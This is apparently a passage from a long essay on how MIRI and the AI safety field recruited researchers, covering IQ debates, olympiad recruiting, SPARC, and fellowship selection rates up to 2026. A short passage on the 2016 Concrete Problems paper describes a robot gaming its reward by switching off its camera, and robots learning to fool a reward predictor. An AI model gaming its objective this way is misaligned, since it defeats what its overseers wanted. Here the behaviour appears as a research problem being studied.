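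Salamon tried again in May 2010 with *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*. She wrote "Don't be intimidated", but in the same sentence she described the institute as containing most of the smartest people she had ever met, which may have made the advice less reassuring to nervous readers. Visits could now last from a week to three months, and the desirable traits now included a tendency to win maths competitions. She also argued that so few people were working on the problem that one more might plausibly tip the balance. Yudkowsky's readers were more used to hearing small numbers described as a sign that few people were good enough.

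LessWrong readers gave points, called karma, to almost anyone who announced that they had sent an email. One reader saw this as encouragement for people who feared they weren't good enough. Another joked that a user's total karma measured their intelligence, and that their IQ was at least 115 + 5 ln(karma + 1), which included fifteen points above the average just for being on the site. A reader whose estimated IQ was 152 under this formula hoped everyone was joking, because the estimate was about 20 points off.

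### Hoping for a small enough problem

In another LessWrong thread, an aspiring researcher was hoping for "some VERY far removed sub-sub-problem". Someone had suggested that there are always smaller problems for people who feel less capable, and that an established researcher could direct newcomers until they learned what they could do. The aspiring researcher thought this might work, but that everything Yudkowsky had said suggested otherwise and was very well argued.

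The other reader had read most of Yudkowsky's essays and couldn't recall an explicit argument against dividing the work. This reader suggested, for example, that someone could design an experimental program that combined and generalised concepts, without the care that a Friendly AI requires. Friendly AI specialists could later examine the best attempts and decide whether any was fit to include.

The aspiring researcher then recalled reading something that had left a strong impression, which said that anyone with an IQ "below 9000" should do nothing except give the institute money. (At the time, people online jokingly used 9000 to mean an absurdly large number.) This sounded so odd that the researcher wondered whether the memory was wrong. When somebody posted a link to the recruiting page, the researcher recognised it immediately, but explained that the 9000 was an interpretation and that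 the page probably hadn't mentioned IQ at all.

The memory was partly accurate. The page was very demanding, but the researcher had forgotten that it also included a few separate tasks for people who were not geniuses. These were roughly what this person was hoping for, though a beginner would have had little chance of getting one because Yudkowsky wanted the best hackers he could find.

### A former associate's advice

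In *Mini-FAQ on Artificial Intelligence*, Starglider answered similar questions from members of a science-fiction message board. Starglider had been a research associate at the institute from late 2004 to late 2005 and was by then the technical director of a small software company that hoped to work on general AI later.

A teenager asked whether not knowing how to program would be a problem. Starglider replied that a contributor to AGI didn't need to be a spectacular programmer, "just a competent one". Starglider added that designing a seed AI depended more on the theory of computation than on fluency in a programming language, and that very good programmers were easier to find than qualified AI designers.

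Starglider was less encouraging about intelligence in another answer, estimating that useful work on AGI required two to four years of intensive study by someone who already had a strong grounding in computer science, could program competently and was "highly intelligent". For anyone without those traits it was "probably hopeless", and hobbyists who spent a few hours a week on the problem had essentially no chance, however clever they were. Starglider also recommended the recruiting page to anyone who hoped to work on general AI and had some idea of its dangers. Starglider, who had worked at the institute, thus endorsed the page while telling a teenager that competent programming was enough, although readers outside the institute had mostly taken the page to mean something harsher.

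The FAQ also describes several levels of skill, rising from ordinary programming to the design of specialised AI, then the design of general AI, and finally the formal theory of Friendly AI. Starglider thought people needed some basic aptitude, as they do for a musical instrument, and then many years of daily practice. In his 2008 essays, Yudkowsky had ranked people by native ability, which gives readers no idea what to do next.

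Starglider recalled many arguments at the institute over the value of real-world experience. Starglider said it was often valuable, while Yudkowsky "thought higher IQ always trumped it". This is one side's brief recollection, and "always" may be an exaggeration. But the account fits Yudkowsky's low opinion of doctorates in AI, and few other sources report how he weighed intelligence against experience.

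When someone said they had little confidence in their ability to tell a good AI idea from a bad one, Starglider congratulated them on assessing themselves more realistically than most people entering the field. Starglider advised them to read a hundred varied papers and said the common mistakes would then start to stand out. This was better advice than the recruiting page gave similar readers, because it treated doubt as a reason to study and gave them a way to find out whether the doubt was justified.

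Asked whether every contribution helped to develop Friendly AI, Starglider said no. People would know only in retrospect which projects had been worthwhile, and a gift to an unsafe project could do harm. Donors had to guess from publications and demonstrations, so they couldn't tell whether a charity that produced neither was doing anything. Starglider, who wished the institute well, said it had recently had this problem "really badly". Karnofsky asked the institute for much the same kind of evidence in 2011.

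### Criticism of the institute's tone

A graduate student in pure mathematics, posting as multifoliaterose, thought that Yudkowsky's claims about himself were driving able people away from the whole subject. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), the student argued that people lower their opinion of an idea each time someone associated with it says something unbelievable. An advocate who lacks credibility therefore makes listeners less willing to think about existential risk, even if what he says is true. The effect also reaches people who never heard him, because they don't want to be associated with a disreputable cause.

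The student had met many intelligent people in graduate school, and most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. The post's main example is Yudkowsky's answer about the meteorite, in which he said he knew of nobody else who could take over his project. The student thought people would easily take this as a claim that Yudkowsky's work was worth more to humanity than almost anyone else's.

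Yudkowsky had not said that in the answer, but readers needed only one more premise to infer it, that the project was the most important in the world. Salamon had written in her May call that the institute was tackling "the world's most important task". These readers were combining things the institute had said, whereas the reader who remembered an IQ of 9000 had added something new.

The student concluded that donations to the institute probably did more harm than good, and advised donors to withhold money until it required its staff to be more careful. Carl Shulman thought the institute had done some damage to the cause but had helped it on balance. Neither had survey data. The student was generalising only from acquaintances in mathematics, though the institute particularly wanted mathematicians.

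The student said that Michael Vassar, the institute's president, believed that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be worth attracting. The student admitted that this might be a misunderstanding and asked Vassar to state his view publicly. A commenter on the post defended a similar policy, preferring a few really good rationalists as allies to many mediocre ones who would think "oh, cool" and do nothing. The commenter cared about the top 5 per cent rather than the average reader, but also about how widely the ideas spread, because that determined how many people the 5 per cent was drawn from.

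If 10,000 people hear about the institute and its tone drives away half of them at random, about 250 of the 500 people in the top 5 per cent are left. The policy works only if the tone mainly repels people outside the top group, and the student's experience in graduate school suggested otherwise. The student also argued that someone could dismiss Yudkowsky too quickly without being irrational in general, and could still become a useful researcher. Most people the student knew with a similarly high IQ were much less open to strange ideas. A forbidding or eccentric tone would therefore select for openness, which the institute could mistake for ability.

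Other readers reacted differently. One had become interested in the subject because Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning were so clear, and so was willing to hear out his stranger claims. The student replied that Yudkowsky could do harm on average without repelling everyone. Another reader admired him for saying what he believed in interviews when most people would have backed away, and thought listeners would notice if he became evasive. Someone asked what Yudkowsky should say if a donor wanted to know whether the institute's work was worth more than everybody else's. The student answered that organisations commonly withhold some information until asked.

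The advice to donate also made one newcomer suspicious, who wrote of being told "This problem is too complicated for you to help with directly" and then being asked for money. Yet the newcomer could see a financial case for provocative statements. People who think the institute is mad give it nothing, but neither do people who have never heard of it, so polarising opinion might increase its income. Another reader pointed out that funding agencies, companies and "bright young people deciding on their careers" mattered too. For them, a bad impression is worse than none, because a student who has dismissed the subject may not look at it again.

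Two readers had objections that went beyond tone. One thought the effort depended far too much on Yudkowsky and the people around him, since nobody should expect any particular person to solve a hard problem. Einstein, for example, may have been the best candidate to find a unified theory of physics, and he never did. Someone replied that too few people understood the problem yet to form a field that could share the work, but expected this to improve visibly within ten years. The other critic thought the institute was too far removed from professional science. Researchers who study epidemics, for example, get used to justifying their claims because they have to satisfy reviewers and government funders.

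In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, published that October, the student described the whole series of posts as in a sense a failure, and saw the irony of this after urging others to pay attention to public relations. In January 2012, a LessWrong reader linked to the original post in a comment on another post, *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem*. In a note added to the original post in February 2014, the student called its picture of the institute somewhat unrepresentative, and said that the concerns had been legitimate but less important than they had seemed, and did not apply to MIRI at that time.

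### A machine-learning researcher in 2017

Jeff Kaufman had been asking people in machine learning about the risks of superintelligence. He wrote in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* that many didn't know anyone was trying to reduce them, and that others associated the effort mainly with Yudkowsky, MIRI and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The researcher who cited the recruiting page to him in 2017 was not worried about being good enough, but had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and of everything the researcher connected with him, including effective altruism.

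The researcher's hostility resembles the effect that multifoliaterose had predicted, but Kaufman's account doesn't show that the recruiting page caused it. Kaufman reports only that the researcher brought up the page as an example. The researcher reacted just as badly to Yudkowsky's paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which is about how a mind works, not who should study it. Kaufman also doesn't say which parts of the page sounded like a crank's, so the remarks about geniuses may have mattered less than the joke about doctorates or the confidence of the whole plan.

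Kaufman had at first thought the page was a parody of Yudkowsky. He knew it was old but found it much easier to evaluate than Yudkowsky's more recent work, and he asked his readers whether he should take it into account when judging the MIRI of 2017. An expert with an hour to spare would also have been tempted to judge MIRI by the page, because a recruiting page is easier to assess quickly than unfamiliar research.

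## Recruiting from mathematics olympiads, 2009 to 2014

In a 2009 LessWrong discussion about recruiting the kind of people Google hires, Yudkowsky replied that they were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted competitors from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the programming olympiads, other young superstars and some experienced older ones, in as varied a group as he could fit into a very small team. He said the professional skills he needed did not exist yet, so he looked for proof of talent and of fast learning.

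The IMO is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Each country may send up to six students, who work on six problems over two days. A perfect score is 42 points, and about half of the contestants win a medal.

Yudkowsky's reason is sensible as far as it goes, because an employer who can't ask for experience has to ask for something else. But olympiad problems have known solutions that a teenager can find in a few hours, and the institute's problems did not. A reader who had been to the programming olympiad raised this at the time. He was now doing a PhD, and was finding that small-scale problem solving did not necessarily help him see analogies between theories or guess which line of research would work out. He had also met people at Google whom he considered deeply brilliant. Still, he thought the national training camps would gladly host a guest lecture from the institute. Someone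 on the institute's side liked the idea, but the only former camp students they knew had attended the American mathematics and computing camps.

### Why the institute wanted new mathematics

In June 2012, Muehlhauser turned the preference into a plan in two posts from a series for donors on how to "purchase" a reduction in AI risk. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, he wrote that much of the work on Friendly AI required researchers "to invent new math", so the institute aimed its recruiting at mathematicians and computer scientists.

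A year earlier, the institute's staff had told Karnofsky that their central problem was how to build something that could keep modifying its own source code while holding a constant overall goal. Before replacing itself with a redesigned version, a cautious AI would try to prove that the new version would pursue the same goal. The new version will act on whatever it proves, so the old one has to show that those proofs are reliable. If both versions reason in the same logical system, the old one must prove that its own system is reliable. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The AI could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but after many such rewrites it would be able to prove very little.

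Louie Helm, who worked at the institute, wrote in early 2013 that someone would have to find a way around Gödel's results before anyone could safely build a self-improving AI. He had once assumed that Friendly AI was mostly a programming problem but had come to think it was mostly a mathematical one (*Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*).

Muehlhauser qualified this in the comments, saying that most of the open problems were still philosophy. Researchers first had to turn them into mathematical problems, and that step would probably need new mathematics. He gave the example of Claude Shannon, who turned loose ideas about information into a mathematical theory. The institute was looking for great mathematicians and, at that stage, was not trying to hire great programmers. Muehlhauser had originally written "new fundamental math". A reader objected that existing mathematics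 could express most problems, and that it was premature to call the missing parts fundamental while everyone was so confused about the topic. Muehlhauser agreed and deleted "fundamental".

Shannon's example does not fit the olympiad very well, because much of his achievement was finding a useful definition of information, while olympiad contestants receive their problems fully stated. A medal is good evidence that someone can solve a hard problem after another person has made it precise, but by Muehlhauser's own account, solving it was the later half of the work.

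Researchers also disagreed about whether the problem called for proofs at all. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 meeting on MIRI's strategy, Yudkowsky argued about this with two critics, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who was then a biophysicist. Steinhardt thought MIRI relied too much on formal proof and too little on statistical evidence about how a system behaves. Yudkowsky answered that statistical testing could not give even 90 per cent confidence in a superintelligence, because the system would face conditions nobody had been able to test. Muehlhauser said he concentrated on technical research partly because it attracted "higher-g thinkers" (g is psychologists' name for general intelligence) more easily than strategy research did. He wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to work on both. Steinhardt called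 this oversimplified, because people have different skills and he wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best ones for this problem.

It was unsettled whether AI safety required proofs about self-modifying programs or an understanding of systems that learn from data. The institute needed logicians for the first and people who had built such systems for the second. The AI systems of the 2020s learn from data, and engineers can prove very little about them, which supports Steinhardt's view of what researchers would have to work with. Yudkowsky could reply that the systems are unsafe for exactly that reason, but anyone who wants to make them safer still needs to know how they work.

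### A summer camp and a Harry Potter novel

Muehlhauser wanted young people because he thought they were more open to radical ideas, had not yet committed to a career and were better at inventing mathematics. He called *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic, one of the institute's best tools for reaching them. He said a surprisingly large proportion of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it, though he gave no figure. The institute planned to print the opening chapters cheaply in Taiwan and distribute them to leading departments. It also planned to send *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays from Oxford University Press, to lists of bright students. With more money, it would sponsor the IMO and maintain a network of mathematically gifted supporters, each ready to talk to a promising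 student and then introduce them to the next supporter.

The most developed project was SPARC, a free summer camp on rationality for secondary-school students who were exceptionally good at mathematics. It ran from 6 to 13 August 2012 and cost roughly $30,000, about a sixteenth of what the institute had been spending each year. The organisers filled the places largely by writing to students they wanted. Muehlhauser said there would be no classes on existential risk, but he expected the camp to draw talented people towards effective ways of doing good.

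A reader asked why this should work better than the existing mathematics camps, which had good teachers and more money, when the institute could approach those camps' students a few years later. The reply was that other camps taught different things and "don't put these young students into contact with us". Another reader checked the dates of seven other summer programmes and found that three ended after SPARC began. A student at one of those three would have had to leave early to attend SPARC, so it was partly competing for the people it most wanted.

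Readers also questioned Muehlhauser's claim about age. One pointed out that Yudkowsky was already 32, and asked whether the institute would turn away the physicist Edward Witten, who was 60. Muehlhauser answered, "No, obviously not". One commenter summarised a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton. In it, mathematicians' output peaked in their late twenties or early thirties and later fell to less than a quarter of its maximum, but the average quality of each contribution did not change with age. The commenter then recalled once citing studies in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive, and another reader noted that those studies used newer data.

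Even by Simonton's figures, a 17-year-old at SPARC was ten years or more from the peak. A critic estimated that recent olympiad contestants would need five to ten years before they could do basic research. The reply was "Yes. So?", because the institute could use that time to interest them in rationality and existential risk. That plan is reasonable for anyone who expects the problem to last for decades, but it is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's talk of crunch time. An institute in a hurry should have put more effort into finding 30-year-old mathematicians.

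### "Superhero mathematicians"

In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, which he posted on 6 June 2012, Muehlhauser said he was looking for "superhero mathematicians". They had to be highly intelligent and especially good at mathematics, "probably at the IMO medal-winning level". They also had to be trustworthy, altruistic, determined, unusually rational, and so committed to reducing the risk from AI that they could not be tempted to take what they knew to a hedge fund or Google. He admitted that the number of such people on Earth might be very close to zero.

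The institute would therefore have to create some. Muehlhauser thought mathematical ability was harder to change than the other traits, so he proposed starting with people who had it and teaching them about rationality and the risks of AI. The institute would concentrate on the few who became deeply committed, choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and hard-working of them, and try them out for three months.

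An example with invented numbers shows how much each requirement shrinks the pool of candidates. Suppose one person in 10,000 meets the mathematical standard, which is 700,000 people in a world of seven billion. Suppose also that each of the other five traits is found in one person in ten, and that all six requirements are independent. Only seven people meet all six. If the institute lowers the mathematical standard to one in 1,000, it has 70 candidates. It would also have 70 if it kept the original standard and dropped any one of the other traits.

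A medallist from a science olympiad suggested something similar in the comments. He had procrastinated over the first round, handed in incomplete work, and still won a medal at the international competition. He didn't think medallists were especially altruistic or determined. Two of his former teammates had told him they were studying medicine "to make money". He advised the institute to accept a much wider range of mathematical ability if it also wanted people who were trustworthy and committed. A young mathematician added that building a theory takes a few people with many creative ideas and a larger number who can understand and develop them. He said that many mathematicians know they belong to the larger group, and that it might be cheaper to hire some of them.

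Muehlhauser's worry about secrets explains some of his reluctance. He thought most of the work would concern AI design, which careless builders could misuse, so each new colleague might leave with dangerous knowledge. But that is a reason to be strict about trust rather than talent, because a less gifted mathematician is no more likely to take a secret to Google and probably gets fewer job offers.

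### Was the institute telling people they were too stupid?

A user named Incorrect asked how young programmers should get involved with the institute and how they could find out whether they were qualified. Muehlhauser replied that the institute needed "lots of help besides elite young math/compsci talent" and told the user to write to Helm.

A commenter thought Muehlhauser had dismissed Incorrect too quickly and accused him of promoting a static model of intelligence rather than one in which people can grow. The commenter said that this destroyed a public good. University professors, the commenter wrote, "don't tell students they are too stupid to contribute", and the institute should not do so either. Another reader had understood Muehlhauser to mean only that Incorrect, elite or not, could write to Helm, and Muehlhauser confirmed this. After years of hearing about geniuses, a reader could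 easily mistake a polite referral for an insult.

One person agreed with most of the criticism but disputed its psychology, saying researchers had known for about a century that people's IQ scores change little on average. Professors also do sometimes tell a student that a problem is out of reach. A graduate student who proposes to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, will probably hear this. But a good adviser will then suggest an easier, related problem, so the critic was right about the main point. Others added that a child's score predicts the adult's only loosely, but that large changes are unlikely after the late teens. One participant believed that above a certain level of intelligence, conscientiousness matters more and is easier to improve, but admitted having only anecdotes when asked for evidence.

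An IQ score is only a rank, so the evidence that scores are stable shows less than these readers supposed. If everyone in a class learns calculus, they can all do something new even if their ranking stays the same. The programmer of 2005 would probably have much the same IQ in 2012, but after several years of study she might solve problems that had been far beyond her. She needed to know whether she could learn enough for the work, and her IQ was only a rough guide to that.

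The growth model comes from the psychologist Carol Dweck, who claimed in Scientific American's *The Secret to Raising Smart Kids* that people achieve more when teachers encourage them to focus on effort and strategy instead of talent. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that everyone can do every job. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who was prominent on LessWrong, complained in *I Will Never Have The Ability To Clearly Explain My Beliefs About Growth Mindset* that her usual test makes children choose between effort and ability as explanations of success. It has no option for children who think that ability matters and that hard work still helps. Most people in the 2012 discussion seem to have believed both.

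Several readers asked why the work required elite mathematicians. One, who had found the institute's suggested reading less intimidating than expected, asked why an ordinary graduate student in mathematics would not do, and which problems were unusually hard. Muehlhauser replied that he would have liked to hand over a document called *Open Problems in Friendly AI*, but it didn't exist yet. Another reader saw little evidence that the problems were hard, because top academics had never worked on them as they had on the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested that Friendly AI might just need a lot of fairly straightforward work. It is equally possible that the experts had stayed away because they could see no way to begin.

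Someone then asked Muehlhauser whether he was sure that raw mathematical talent was the best predictor of the ability to state a vague problem precisely, a skill the questioner associated more with programming. "No, I'm not sure", Muehlhauser answered. He said the emphasis on raw talent was aimed more at a later stage, when Yudkowsky would lead a team in a basement. Yudkowsky had no experience managing research teams, and Muehlhauser corrected himself to say that Yudkowsky would guide the team. Yudkowsky didn't think he should manage it, so the institute still had to find its "Oppenheimer", after the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb.

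This was a large concession, because the institute was still trying to state its research problems in 2012 and its director was unsure whether it was recruiting for the right kind of talent to do that. SPARC was defensible as preparation for a team in the 2020s, but it was a poor reason for a capable adult to stay away in 2012.

### What a medal could show

Other readers asked why the institute was so attached to the olympiad. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, guessed that the reason was Paul Christiano, a research associate of the institute who had won a silver medal. Someone on the institute's side replied that "we were IMO fetishists before we met Paul" and invited readers to name any stronger predictor of raw mathematical ability than the IMO, the Putnam (a contest for North American undergraduates) or a perfect score on the mathematics SAT at an early age.

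One reader proposed judging candidates by their original research, but another commenter explained why that works badly for teenagers. Few teenagers get the chance to do research, and people who had sat on admissions committees had told the commenter that most of what they produced was bad. The commenter had also heard rumours of one programme in which the supervisor planned the research in advance and led students through it. By contrast, anyone can take a standard test, and everyone faces the same questions.

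The most careful defence came in a comment evidently written by Christiano. He wrote that contests miss most people of comparable ability, but that until someone starts a research career, they produce far fewer false positives than almost any other outside sign. SPARC had relied heavily on contests to choose students, partly because its instructors knew the contest community and had credibility there. He took "medal-winning level" as a loose term for something like the top 0.01 per cent, most of whom have no medal, though some medallists fall below that level. He called himself "a very marginal IMO medalist" who could easily have won no medal.

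A rough calculation supports him. About 130 million people are born each year, so the top 0.01 per cent of them is 13,000 people. The IMO awards fewer than 300 medals a year. Even if every medallist belonged to that group, about 98 per cent of it would have no medal. An institute that wrote only to medallists would contact few unsuitable people, but it would miss nearly everyone it wanted.

It would also miss more of them from some backgrounds than from others. One commenter had known two IMO medallists at university, both of whom had been through early tutoring programmes and had a mathematics professor for a parent. Another replied that many top scorers train alone or on free websites. Both can be true, since a website helps only children who have heard of the contests. Jonathan Plucker, an education professor at Johns Hopkins University, makes the broader complaint in Education Next's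 *Serving the Math Whiz Kids* that American schools fail to find enough mathematical talent, especially among students from low-income families.

Companies did not seem to value olympiad medals consistently. An IMO gold medallist, whose country had won only four golds, said that nobody had contacted them about a job in twenty years. They added that the medal was no longer a good guide to their skills because they had hardly used mathematics since university. A silver medallist from the programming olympiad, however, had heard from many finance firms and startups. If the gold medallist's experience was typical of mathematics medallists, the institute had found very able people whom few employers were pursuing.

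A critic worried that recruiting through contests would still depend on applicants' opinions of themselves. The institute asked people who had done well on the Putnam to send an email, but many of them probably thought they had been lucky. The critic suggested that the institute either publish a score above which everyone should write in, or collect the names of everyone interested and judge them itself. Salamon had adopted the second policy for the Visiting Fellows.

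### Olympiad scores and later research

Nobody in the 2012 discussion cited a study of what medallists went on to do. The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé later published one, *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), which compared the scores of about 4,700 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000 with their later careers. Each additional point was associated with about 2.6 per cent more mathematics publications and 4.5 per cent more citations. If those percentages compound, ten more points would correspond to about 29 per cent more publications and 55 per cent more citations. Ten points is just over half the usual gap between the bronze and gold cutoffs in those years. In 1995, for example, the cutoffs were 19 for bronze and 37 for gold.

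The relation is strongest at the top. Agarwal and Gaulé calculated that a gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best departments. Yudkowsky could have used this in 2008, since it suggests that a contest taken at 17 can provide information that years of postgraduate selection do not. But only about a fifth of the competitors took a doctorate in mathematics. Competitors from low-income countries also published about a third less than those from rich countries with equally high scores, so opportunity mattered a great deal even among people with proven talent.

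The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins in 1971, covers a wider range of ability. Stanley gave the SAT, a test for university applicants, to children of about 13. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported in 2007 on what 2,409 of them had achieved 25 years after the test. All had been in roughly the top 1 per cent for their age, but those with scores in the top quarter of the group were considerably more likely than those in the bottom quarter to hold a doctorate or a patent, or to have published scientific research. This counts against the popular idea that extra ability makes no difference above an IQ of about 120 or 130.

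The institute was therefore right that early mathematical ability predicts later research, even among very high scorers. Neither study supports a minimum score for doing useful research. Output rises gradually with the score, and many people near the bottom of these very selective groups did useful research. These data give employers a reason to prefer the higher scorer of two otherwise equal applicants, but not to leave a post unfilled.

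Both studies also measure success in established fields, where journals, examiners and patent offices can recognise good work and earlier researchers have left well-stated problems to work on. Friendly AI had almost none of this in 2012. The correlation may be weaker in a field where people have to decide what the problem is, or stronger if only the most gifted can work without such help. Nobody has followed a group of safety researchers long enough to find out.

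### The workshop and the course list

Christiano is the clearest case of a medallist whose work fits the plan. At a workshop in November 2012 he helped develop what Muehlhauser called probabilistic metamathematics, an attempt to get round some of the logical obstacles to self-reference by letting a system assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs. By October 2013 he had presented the latest version at Harvard and was preparing it for a journal. The medal shows that he was very good at mathematics at school, but by his own estimate he might easily have missed it, and he would have brought the same abilities to the workshop without it.

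Helm's *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* set a different kind of standard. It listed 22 university subjects, with a reason for each, links to textbooks and, for most subjects, links to online courses. It began with cognitive science and then the psychology of mistaken reasoning. Most of the rest were mathematics and computer science, from discrete mathematics and linear algebra to model theory and category theory. Several suited an experienced programmer, including functional programming, parallel computing and the automatic checking of programs for errors. Only one course covered machine learning. An older LessWrong list, *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*, had already included advanced textbooks on logic, set theory and topology.

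A full-time student who took eight courses a year could finish Helm's list in about three years. Readers soon noticed that he had left out game theory, which an AI would need to deal with other agents. But the programmer of 2005 finally had a standard she could check herself against, by trying the exercises in a textbook on mathematical logic. Helm also told readers not to be discouraged if their classmates on a good mathematics course were at least as clever as they were. He said the institute rarely heard from anyone who knew most of the material and wanted to work on Friendly AI, so anyone who did was "special" and should write to him.

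Nate Soares wrote the guide that replaced Helm's list in November 2014. He said the list had started him, more than a year earlier, on the path to becoming a MIRI researcher. Before joining MIRI, he was a software engineer at Google.

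## Entry standards for safety research since 2015

Soares's 2014 guide prepared readers to do mathematical research on AI that nobody had built. Over the next few years, most safety research became experimental work on existing AI systems. Researchers trained a model, looked for a way it misbehaved, tried to correct that behavior, and measured whether the correction had worked. Programmers could do much of this work, and research teams began to hire them.

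### Experiments on trained models

Amodei and Steinhardt, who had argued with Yudkowsky about formal proofs in 2013, helped set the new direction. In June 2016 they published Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Christiano and three other colleagues. It described five problems that researchers could study with existing machine learning, using a cleaning robot as the main example. A robot rewarded only for cleaning might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it. If it is rewarded whenever it sees no mess, it might switch off its camera.

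A year later, Christiano and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that people recognise easily but can hardly describe in a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips and from each pair chose the one that looked more like a backflip. One program learned to predict the person's choices, and another learned the movements that the first program rated highly. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach the backflip.

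A project like this is easy to divide among several people. One programmer can build the page where people compare clips, another can train the program that predicts their choices, and a third can check whether the robot has learned to fool it. They have to agree on a data format, but none of them needs a theory of intelligence. Reason's 2001 plan for volunteers to write components needed fixed connections between the parts. A finished language model has them, because it takes in text and produces text. A hundred teams can test the same model without consulting each other, and they can repeat an experiment on a small model if it goes wrong.

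In 2003 Yudkowsky expected to have only a few separate tasks for good hackers. By 2018 the number of such tasks was growing. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, a guide by the Google Brain engineer Catherine Olsson, said that coding experiments and prototypes suited some safety questions better than abstract mathematics did. Some research teams therefore wanted more software engineers.

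### From a doctorate to six weeks of preparation

80,000 Hours' early test of fit for technical research was whether readers had a chance of getting into one of the five best graduate schools in machine learning, though it treated this as a good sign, not a requirement. Engineers who had worked at Google or similarly competitive companies might also train for research, or take an engineering job on a safety team. Few people met either standard, but readers could check whether they did without deciding whether they were geniuses, because universities and employers had already judged them.

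Olsson's guide came with an example of a much shorter route. Daniel Ziegler had left a doctoral programme in machine learning and applied to OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' notes for a podcast with him and Olsson, he got the job after about six weeks of preparation, whereas the doctorate might have taken six years. He thought many other people could do the same. He and Olsson advised people to "just dive in" and learn what the work required by doing it.

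Ziegler had already won a place on a doctoral programme at Stanford, and Olsson had left one in computational neuroscience. Six weeks was therefore the extra preparation that an already highly selected person needed, and it can't be used to estimate how long an average programmer would take. Still, a doctorate was evidently unnecessary for at least some of the work. The advice to dive in also gave readers a way to test themselves with little commitment, which the 2003 recruiting page had not offered.

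In *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*, Carey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute who coached people entering AI safety, said engineers often told him they wanted to quit their jobs and apply for safety work.

### Getting a place in 2026

Many newcomers now enter the field through a training fellowship. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its fellows programme for 2025, it planned to take 10 to 15 people for six months and hoped that each would finish a research paper. It mainly wanted mid-career technical professionals, but people new to safety research were equally welcome if they could show "exceptional technical ability" and commitment. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65 per cent have published work from their fellowship.

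Applicants don't need a doctorate, machine learning experience or published papers, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice for engineering students at the University of Southern California. The main technical requirement is to program well in Python. The programmer of 2005 could have met it after some practice, but she would still have had to compete for a place.

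MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London that began in late 2021, has similar entry rules. In January 2026 it told applicants that experience of machine learning helped but wasn't necessary, and that many successful fellows came from mathematics, physics or policy research. It pays $1,600 a week for twelve weeks and provides housing, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. The institute's Visiting Fellows of 2009 got room and board but no pay, so people without savings can now try the work more easily.

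Competition for places is severe. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 126 of 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 got offers, or about one in seventeen. It is part of an unsigned analysis on a website separate from MATS's own, so outsiders can't easily confirm who wrote it, but the number of offers fits the 120 places MATS had announced.

| Track | Applied | Offers | Share |
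|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants could choose several tracks, so the rows overlap and the percentages are a poor guide to which track was hardest to enter.

A language model screened applicants first and removed only about 10 per cent. Another automated stage graded the remaining applicants' materials and reduced their number to 804. Mentors reviewed those 804, invited 519 to a test or an interview, and ranked 189 as people they would take.

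For the empirical track, research skills made up 50 per cent of the automated score, technical ability 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. MATS divided technical ability among machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics, with mathematics accounting for 7 per cent of the total score.

MATS also counted an applicant's mark for research skills at only 60 per cent if their experience was in a distant field. Someone with a perfect research mark would lose 2 points out of 10, more than the 1.75 points available for mathematics and software engineering together. The formula strongly favoured people who had already done related research, although MATS told newcomers that they didn't need experience in AI safety.

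Applicants on the empirical track could also take a test of "research taste", the skill of choosing promising questions and sensible next steps. About 394 of the roughly 600 who reached the final stage took it, according to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. In 2012 Muehlhauser was not sure that raw mathematical talent was the best guide to a similar skill.

Some researchers still do the older kind of work and hold applicants to its standards. Abram Demski, one of the mentors listed in MATS's *Summer 2026*, studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system. He wrote that an applicant's fit was roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". By this rule, someone with 6 out of 10 in both would fit better than someone with 9 in mathematics and 3 in philosophy. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, wanted a strong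 background in mathematics. But Arthur Conmy, who supervises experiments on the inner workings of models, most wanted people who carry out projects fast. He found it easier to steer a fellow's choice of next step than to teach speed from scratch.

The required ability depends on the project, even within one fellowship. A programmer who can't follow a proof in mathematical logic has little chance with Demski but might do very well with Conmy.

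### Do the tests find good researchers?

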